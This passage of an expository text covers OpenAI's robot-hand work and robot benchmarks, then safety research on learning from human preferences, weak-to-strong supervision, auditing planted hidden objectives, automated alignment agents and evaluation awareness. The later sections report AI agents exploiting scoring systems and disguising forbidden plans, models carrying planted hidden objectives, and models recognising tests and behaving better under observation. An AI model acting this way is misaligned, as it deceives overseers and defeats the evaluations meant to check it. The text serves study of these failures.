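Without randomisation in training, the hand usually failed straight away, but with it the hand could turn the block again and again. Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated practice in a single simulation, while reaching a similar level in the randomised ones took about 100.

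The team also learned things that the score didn't measure. Fewer sensors could work better. The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but the team left them out because their readings depended on conditions such as air pressure and temperature, which were hard to simulate. The team expected that making decisions every 40 milliseconds instead of every 80 would help, but the hand did no better. One engineer also kept getting much better results than his colleagues with the same policy, because his faster laptop hid a timing bug that made the hand perform worse for them.

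OpenAI also trained a new policy for an eight-sided prism, using the same random variations as for the block, and it worked well. A policy trained for a ball managed only a few successes in a row, perhaps because nobody had varied the properties that affect rolling. The method could work for a new object, but only if people varied the right properties.

### Letting the training widen the ranges

Choosing these variations by hand took months. The team repeatedly picked ranges, trained a policy, tested it on the robot and adjusted the ranges. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced much of this work with *automatic domain randomisation* (ADR), which makes the simulations more varied as the policy improves.

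1. Give each physical parameter a range that contains only one value. For the control policy, OpenAI took this value from measurements of the real robot.
2. Create practice environments by drawing a random value for every parameter from its current range, and train the policy in them.
3. In some runs, pick one parameter at random and set it to the bottom or top of its range. Draw the other parameters as usual, and record how many targets the policy reaches.
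4. After enough runs at that end of the range, take the average and compare it with a high and a low threshold.
5. If the average reaches the high threshold, move that end outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below the low threshold, move the end inwards. Otherwise leave it where it is, then clear the results and carry on.

As an invented example, suppose gravity varies between 9.4 and 10.4 metres per second squared, the step is 0.2, and the thresholds are 10 and 20 targets. If the policy averages 24 targets when gravity is 10.4, the top of the range moves up to 10.6. An average of 8 moves it down to 10.2, and an average of 15 leaves it at 10.4. The software tests the bottom of the range separately, so a policy that works well with heavy objects but badly with light ones can have a lopsided range.

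Testing at the ends makes sense because the average over the whole range could hide a failure there. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14. The real hand would never operate at those extremes, but a policy that works at them can't depend on a cube falling at one exact rate.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the variety of the simulations by

$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right),$$

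where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of each range. This is the average logarithm of the widths. An increase of 0.7 means that the ranges are typically about twice as wide.

To see whether ADR helped, they returned to the block task and tested each policy 500 times in simulation, using the old manually chosen ranges, and 10 times on the real hand. The table gives the average number of targets reached, out of 50.

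| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 policy, as tested in 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| The same policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR policy with the longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The new policy with hand-chosen ranges scored higher in simulation than the ADR policy trained for the same time, but on the real hand the ADR policy reached about five times as many targets. The simulation score was a proxy for performance on the robot, and here it gave the wrong ranking.

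The same thing happened with vision. In simulation, a network trained without varied images misjudged a cube's orientation by about 4 degrees, compared with about 6.5 degrees for one trained with them. On real images, the error was 129 degrees for the network trained without varied images and 8 degrees for the one trained with them.

The comparison with hand-chosen ranges makes ADR look slightly better than it should, because OpenAI had changed the robot since 2018 without adjusting the old ranges to match. In 2018, after months of adjustment, hand-chosen ranges had produced a score of 18.8. The ADR policy with the longest training beat that too, but it had trained on a larger scale. The case for ADR is that it did at least as well without the manual work.

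### Turning the faces of a Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is much harder to handle than a block. The hand has to turn one layer without turning the rest, and if a layer is slightly out of line, the others can jam. The team built a simulated cube from 26 pieces. At first it jammed much too easily because the pieces had perfectly sharp edges. Trimming the edges made it behave more like a real one.

The simulated hand was also inaccurate. When the team sent the same commands to both hands, the joints visibly moved differently. In the real robot's fingers, as in human ones, the joint nearer the palm bends before the one at the tip, but the simulated joints moved together by about the same amount. Correcting this improved performance significantly. On the real robot, tendons and cables kept breaking, so the team modified the hand to reduce the strain on them and built software that could detect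 a broken tendon during a test.

Training lasted several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team kept changing the network's design, and starting again each time would have lost weeks or months of progress, so it first trained each new network to imitate the old one's choices, then continued training. This served the same purpose as the surgery on the Dota network, but it also worked when the new design was completely different, as long as the available actions stayed the same.

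Akkaya and colleagues gave the hand a solved cube and had it perform a 43-step scramble, made up of 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. This is about as hard as solving the cube, which takes the same kinds of movement in reverse. Starting with a solved cube also meant that nobody had to scramble it correctly before each trial. They counted the scramble as half done when the hand reached 22 steps, including 15 quarter-turns. They tested each policy in 10 trials.

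| Policy | How the system sensed the cube's faces | Average steps | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same best policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

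The best policy completed the full scramble in 2 of 10 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The difference between sensors and cameras is clearer in the average number of steps, which fell by more than half when the team removed the sensors.

A 20% success rate can also understate the hand's skill, because the task has 43 steps. If each step succeeded 96% of the time, independently of the others, the hand would complete all 43 in only $0.96^{43}$, or 17%, of trials. At 99% per step, it would succeed in 65% of trials. The full scramble also takes 26 quarter-turns to solve, the most any cube needs, and almost every cube can be solved in fewer.

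### Signs that the hand adapted

ADR eventually widens its ranges so much that a policy of limited size can't memorise a separate solution for every set of physical conditions. Akkaya and colleagues thought this would push the policy to work out the conditions during each trial, using its memory. The network's connections stay fixed after training, so anything it learns during a trial has to be stored in that memory.

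They looked for this in 10,000 simulated trials for each condition. The policy eventually took about 4 seconds to flip the cube, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. They measured these times only in trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest simulations would have dropped out early and made the policy appear to speed up.

When they wiped the policy's memory after the tenth flip, the next flips became slower again and then sped up. Changing the simulated physics mid-trial had a similar effect, and temporarily made the policy drop the cube more often. When they disabled a random joint, the failure rate jumped and then gradually fell as the policy adapted.

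Some of the improvement after the first flip must have a cause other than adaptation. The policy was slowed much less by having its memory wiped than by starting a trial, because by then the cube was already in a good position in the hand. The policy's recovery after each change is better evidence that it was adapting.

The team also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were barely better than chance at the start of a trial, but more than 80% were correct a few seconds later. Predictions about the mass of a Rubik's cube were only 50% to 60% accurate, perhaps because the policy turned the cube slowly and didn't need information about its mass. Among policies trained on the block, the memory held more information about size when the training ranges were wider. Those policies had also trained for longer,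 so the difference could be due to the wider ranges, the longer training, or both.

All of these measurements come from simulation. On the real hand, the team noticed that the policy seemed to drop the cube more often near the start, which would fit the simulation results, but they didn't count the drops. They also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still make several turns and flips in each case, though the team didn't measure how much worse it did.

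### What the hand had solved

Critics said the title, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, overstated the result. Most people think of a Rubik's cube as a puzzle, and the neural network hadn't solved the puzzle. An existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the moves, and the hand carried them out.

Akkaya and colleagues had been open about this. They wrote that the key problem was "sensing and control, *not* finding the solution sequence", and named the solver in the same paragraph. Ordinary software could already find the moves, so training the network to find them would have taught the team nothing about controlling a robot hand. The paper's title made it easy to mistake the result for evidence of machine reasoning.

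The complaint about sensors in the cube is more serious, because sensing was part of the problem the team had set itself. The team's best results depended on a modified cube that reported the angle of each face by Bluetooth. The team used this cube while the vision system wasn't ready, and to test the control policy without vision errors. That is a sensible way to find out which part of a system is failing. But when only cameras tracked the cube, the hand succeeded in 0 out of 10 trials on the full scramble, even though the team had cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the network could tell which way round it was. A separate motion-capture system tracked the fingertips in every trial.

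Machines built to solve Rubik's cubes were already far more reliable than the robot hand. Akkaya and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that those machines couldn't do anything else, while theirs used a general-purpose hand. But they trained one policy for the block and another for the cube, so the policy itself wasn't general-purpose. They could reasonably claim to have made the training method more general, as it had worked for two objects and for both vision and control. Other researchers still use it. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trains a different robot hand to turn a cube in simulation, with ADR widening the randomization ranges as the policy improves.

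### Why OpenAI closed the team

Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics team, announced in 2021 that he had disbanded it. He explained why in the Gradient Dissent interview *What could make AI conscious?*, where he also described the choice of Dota.

His main reason was a lack of data. When the project began, the team thought it could get very far with reinforcement learning and data the robot generated itself. OpenAI had since built GPT-3, a language model that learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This pre-training gave it broad abilities before anyone trained it for a specific task. Zaremba thought that pre-training offered "100X cheaper IQ points", but robotics had no comparable data.

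He saw two ways around this. Somebody might find a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or researchers might build models that understood video as well as GPT-3 handled text. But video needs far more computing power than text, and a model large enough to understand it that well might be too slow to control a robot in real time. OpenAI preferred to work in areas with only one or two such obstacles. Zaremba said that he still believed in the team's approach and that a robotics company should probably have carried on, but OpenAI's goal was AGI, and he thought it had faster ways to make progress.

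Measured against OpenAI's 2016 goal of a household robot, the project failed. After several years, the company had a robot hand that could turn a cube inside a cage full of cameras. It couldn't clear a table, and nobody had tested whether learning to turn the cube would make that easier.

The project was more successful as a test of how far simulated practice could go. It showed that a policy could learn entirely in simulation and then control a complicated real hand, which many people would have doubted in 2016. But the cube took about 130 times as much simulated experience as the block. Somebody also had to build a simulation of each new object and decide which of its properties to vary, and a house contains thousands of objects, many of them soft or full of liquid.

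It's less clear that OpenAI learned from the project that it lacked data. No experiment in the project compared the hand with a pre-trained system, and Zaremba's confidence in pre-training seems to have come mostly from language models. Without GPT-3, OpenAI could have taken the same results as a reason to build bigger simulations. The team's work helped with the decision by giving OpenAI a realistic idea of what working without pre-training required.

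Zaremba didn't regret the work, and said it had given other projects plenty of insights. He said that with a robotics company, he would choose a task with a large enough market, hire many people, record a million examples of the robot's movements, and train a model on them. He thought people in the field were too excited about reinforcement learning and neglected learning from examples.

### A hundred household tasks

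Researchers have since built large collections of examples like this, and tests that resemble housework much more closely than a cube does. *BEHAVIOR* (2021) introduced 100 household activities in simulation and used people's performance in virtual reality as a reference. In the 2026 edition of the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated robot with wheels and two arms attempts 100 activities, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. As *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) explains, competitors get 200 recordings of each activity, made by people controlling the robot remotely. The 20,000 recordings total about 1,950 hours, an average of almost six minutes each.

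OpenAI never said what would count as "basic housework". BEHAVIOR's organisers define success at each task with a list of conditions, such as which objects have to end up where. A run's score is the fraction of these conditions that the robot meets. The robot gets 1.5 times the average time people took in the recordings. In 2025 it got twice the average, so scores from the two years aren't directly comparable, even on the 50 tasks they share.

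*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), by the team that came second that year, reports three rounds of the team's own validation tests, in which results varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | Average score | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Make microwave popcorn | 0.90 to 1.00 | 90% to 100% |
| Cook hot dogs | 0.90 | 80% to 90% |
| Put away toys | 0.89 to 0.90 | 40% to 50% |
| Tidy the living room | 0.53 to 0.70 | 0% to 30% |
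| Chop wood | 0.35 | 0% to 10% |

Partial credit is useful because it separates a robot that nearly finishes from one that does nothing. Without it, most of the hard tasks would score zero, and researchers couldn't tell whether they were improving. But the average score doesn't show how often the robot finishes the job. A robot that meets half of the conditions on every run scores 0.5, and so does one that finishes the whole job on half of its runs and achieves nothing on the rest. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another entry in the challenge, reports average scores close to 0.5 on tasks that the robot never completed in ten attempts. Someone who wants a tidy living room probably cares more about the number of completed runs.

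All of these results are from simulation, so they don't show whether the policies would work on a physical robot, as OpenAI's had to. A policy could do well on BEHAVIOR by relying on some detail of the simulator, as the policy with hand-chosen ranges apparently did.

### Comparing policies on real robots

Real tests would settle this, but they are slow. OpenAI ran 500 simulated trials for each block policy but only 10 on the real hand, and limited the real tests to seven policies because of the expense. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 trials and 16 points with 10. With 10 trials each, a robot that succeeds 60% of the time could score lower than one that succeeds 40% of the time.

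A test on a real robot is also difficult to repeat, whereas software like the Arcade Learning Environment can give every researcher the same game. When OpenAI retested its 2018 policy a year later, the average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0, although the policy was the same. The team had changed the hand in the meantime. Even an unmodified robot changes as its joints wear and its rubber fingertips lose their grip, and another laboratory will have different lighting, tables and cameras.

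One solution is for a central laboratory to test everybody's policies on the same tasks. Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) argue in *RoboArena* that this doesn't work well for policies meant to handle many tasks in many places, because one laboratory can set up only a few of those tasks and places. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities and other academic institutions tested seven policies on the same type of robot, but didn't have to use the same tasks or surroundings. They compared the policies in pairs, in more than 600 test runs.

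Pairs help because both policies face the same conditions. If the lighting is bad, it is bad for both of them. A standard way to combine such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}.$$

Suppose policy A beats policy B in three out of four comparisons at one university, and B beats C in two out of three at another. The model multiplies the odds, 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, and predicts that A would beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, even though nobody has compared them directly. This prediction assumes that a policy's strength is a single number. If A is much better at folding clothes and C is much better at opening drawers, the result will depend on which task the evaluator picks.

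Atreya and colleagues report that their method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at a single site. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so if the runs were spread evenly, each pair would have fewer than 30. That may be enough to tell a good policy from a bad one, but probably not to distinguish two that are almost equally good.

A ranking also can't show whether any of the policies is good enough to use. The best of seven could still fail at most of the tasks people give it. BEHAVIOR's completion rates do measure this, but only for a simulated robot in a simulated house.

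## Safety goals turned into experiments with a score

Safety researchers often can't describe their goal precisely enough to test whether a system meets it. For example, "the system does what people want" doesn't specify which conditions to check. People who supervise a system more capable than themselves also may not be able to tell its good work from its bad work.

Researchers work around this by building an experiment in which somebody knows the right answer and hides it from the system or people being tested. The answer might be a game's real score, a set of correct labels, or an objective that one team has secretly trained into a model. Researchers can then score the result against the hidden answer. But each experiment stands in for a situation where nobody has the answer, so its value depends on how closely it resembles that situation.

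### Learning from human preferences

After its boat-racing agent circled a lagoon for points, OpenAI suggested letting people judge an agent's runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea. It was meant for tasks like scrambling an egg, where people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to write a formula for it. Agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch, so a second network, the reward predictor, learns from a small number of human judgements and supplies the reward for the rest of the practice.

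Three processes run at the same time.

1. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. The software picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. Training adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the comparisons so far.

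The predictor uses the same Bradley–Terry model that can rank robot policies from pairwise tests, but replaces each policy's strength with the total reward predicted for each clip. If the totals for clips A and B are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers the predicted reward for what happened in A and raises it for what happened in B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

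"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on benchmark tasks that already had a reward function, so performance could be scored, but hid the reward from the agent. The agent learned instead from people's comparisons of short clips of its behavior. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent that trained on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, it beat a similar agent that trained on the real score, because people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking a car, which let it learn before it could overtake one. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences don't mean much.

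The method was meant for tasks with no reward function. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time. This task had no hidden score to check against, so the evidence is a video. The researchers also gave the feedback themselves, whereas contractors had made most of the comparisons on the benchmark tasks.

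The hidden scores also revealed a problem with collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. Some agents trained this way on Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The predictor had learned only part of the real reward from early play. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

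Developers later applied the method far beyond its original tasks, to language models, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's responses instead of clips, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) call it a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

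Learning from human comparisons relies on human judgement, which became a much bigger problem when the method was used on language models. Anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet, but Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people couldn't reliably check for safety. Collecting more comparisons would not necessarily help. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, warns that the reward model can make poor inferences if it doesn't account for a person's systematic biases. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but if people consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, extra comparisons reinforce that preference in the reward model.

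### A weak model in place of a person

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the system it supervises. They used a small language model as the supervisor and a large one as the student, because no superhuman model existed for people to supervise.

1. Train the small model on correct labels for a task, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the *weak performance*.
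2. Train the large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. This gives the *student performance*.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the *strong ceiling*.

The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is $12/20 = 0.6$. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, an error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

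The students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Often more than 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% in some cases with a small gap | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
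| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations |

A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task from enormous amounts of text. It needs the labels mostly to identify which task to do. But a student that trains on the labels for too long starts to learn the teacher's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points. Nobody could do this in the real case, because finding that moment requires the correct labels.

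The most successful remedy added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's. This raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, but made results slightly worse when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor.

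The result on the ChatGPT task is the most worrying because that task is a step in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further development.

They also listed ways in which their experiment differs from the real problem.

- **Future models may find it easier to copy their supervisors.** A model trained on human writing could become very good at predicting what a person would say, then give the answer its supervisor expects instead of the best one it knows. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and the larger ones actually copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.
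- **The knowledge may be harder to draw out.** The students had probably read people's discussions of similar tasks. Superhuman knowledge might never have appeared in any text.
- **Nobody knows how superhuman models will be built.** They may learn in ways that today's models don't.

The first two differences could make the results look too good. Burns and colleagues began to address the second by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise image models pretrained without labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet. But *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on this vision benchmark, the PGR falls steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widens. That is a bad sign for the real problem, where the gap could eventually become very large.

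### Looking for an objective that somebody hid

Correct labels can't settle every safety question. A model might answer every test question well while pursuing an objective its developers don't know about. If investigators examined the model and found nothing, nobody could tell whether they had missed something.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues dealt with this by planting an objective themselves. They first trained a language model on invented documents about the mistakes that reward models make, such as giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes. The model also exploited others that were described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

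The researchers gave this model to four teams and asked them to find any worrying behaviour and explain its cause. The teams didn't know the model's objective or how it had learned it. Three teams found the hidden objective, using techniques that included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and examining the model with sparse autoencoders. Nanda thinks sparse autoencoders are most useful in cases like this, where investigators don't know in advance which concept to look for.

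The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. This fits the idea that auditors need access to a model's internals and training data, but with only one such team, we can't tell whether it failed because of its limited access or because of who was on it.

The planted objective was also unusually easy to trace in one respect, because the training data contained documents describing the mistakes that the model exploited. An objective that arose by accident might have no such documents behind it. A game with a single altered model also can't measure false alarms, in which teams report an objective that nobody planted. To measure those, researchers would have to include some ordinary models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) uses the game format for a different problem, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could.

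### Automated alignment researchers

A game with four human teams is slow to repeat. A computer can calculate the PGR as soon as a student finishes training, so AI agents can use it to test one idea after another. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude do this. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences after spending seven days adjusting four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

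Some of the agents' tactics exploited the scoring system. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions and see the score as often as they liked. An agent could change one answer, submit again, and learn from the new score which answer was correct. Agents also tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. The researchers had predicted none of these tactics, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones.

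Because of this, tests on other data are better evidence than the 0.97. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming datasets. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the method improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been noise.

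*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) then applied the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its refusals |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing |
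| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants |
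| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and shared the result. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour, and another AI model checked their code for violations.

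The score on each benchmark is much like the PGR. If a model starts at $b$ and reaches $s$ out of 1, it has closed $(s-b)/(1-b)$ of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which heavily penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 16%. If the score on any one benchmark fails to improve, the total is zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

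The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the agents were far from eliminating the failures. In a series of single runs on sycophancy, for example, they closed about 17% to 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the resulting 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

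This comparison favours the agents because the people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and could learn from each one. For three of the failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero. A single benchmark that didn't improve would be enough to cause that, but an agent could notice the problem and fix it on its next attempt.

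Chen and colleagues also point out that the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points above the true value. They treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising ideas for people to refine, and avoid calling it a direct contest.

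An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while a researcher was paid $150 an hour. But five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, which is not much less than the $1,200 for a researcher's eight-hour day.

It isn't clear how much guidance agents need from people. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. Giving five parallel agents different human ideas didn't help either. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, assigning agents different directions made progress much faster, because agents left to themselves soon converged on a few approaches. The results may differ because Chen's agents all started with a survey of earlier research. Removing the survey lowered the sycophancy score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was only a single run.

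Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In other cases, agents disguised forbidden plans or made training data that imitated a benchmark. None of these attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only cheating that an AI monitor flagged and a second review confirmed, and the researchers warn that an agent more determined to get a high score might hide it better.

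The researchers also tried a case closer to the long-term goal, in which a current model helps to align its successor. Agents using Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agents needed only about 2,400 training examples. They were optimising for that audit, though, so the gap between the two models would probably be wider on a broader set of tests.

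All of this work depends on somebody already having a good test for the failure, on which a bad method has a chance of getting a low score. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why the first limitation is serious. Even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage their research, it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then believe they had aligned a system when they hadn't.

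### When the model recognises the test

A method that improves a model's behavior in general can be hard to tell from one that teaches it to behave well only during tests. In their work on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased *evaluation awareness*, the model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic had encountered this problem with an earlier model.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes at length the safety tests on that 2025 model. Anthropic described Sonnet 4.5 as its most aligned model yet. But Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested it, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness".

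Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all runs, but recognises the test in 80% of runs and always behaves well in those. Then $m_0$, its rate of misbehaviour in the other 20%, is $0.01/0.2$, or 5%. That would be a better guide than 1% to its behaviour in similar situations in real use, where there is no test to recognise.

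Researchers can't measure $a$ just by counting the runs in which a model says it is being tested, because it may recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic therefore looked at Sonnet 4.5's internal activity. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

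So the original scores made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But the rate after suppression may also differ from the true rate. Suppression may leave some awareness in place, which would make the rate too low, or it may disrupt other parts of the model's reasoning and cause misbehaviour itself, which would make the rate too high. Researchers can check for the second problem by making random changes of the same size to the model's activity and seeing whether those also raise the rate.

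Zvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that evaluation awareness was not the main reason for the model's better results, because the model also improved on tests that looked just like ordinary use, where it could not have known it was being tested. He still thinks awareness had some effect in many places. Anthropic's defence, quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, was that models will rarely refuse real requests because they suspect a trick, and that questioning a real situation that seems outlandish is safer than playing along.

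That is a reasonable view of how the model should behave, but it doesn't make the tests reliable. For its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often said it was being tested and probably recognised the scenarios even when it didn't say so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

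More realistic tests would help, but models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. So far, the company has found only modest effects of this recognition on the model's behaviour.

### When a safety score measures capability

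A model can also do better on a safety test simply because it is more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how many safety benchmarks have this problem. The title is their term for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varies most between the models. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's *capabilities score*.

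Finally, they compared this score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both measures except that the last two swap places, $\rho$ is 0.9, or 90%. Ren and colleagues reversed some of the scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

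| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising capable models | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33% |
| Three kinds of jailbreak | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −28% to −43% |
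| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four safety benchmarks were at least as closely tied to capability as those tests were to each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. More capable models, however, tended to be more sycophantic. The trend was almost as strong in models that had not been trained as chat assistants, which suggests that learning from human preferences wasn't the only cause.

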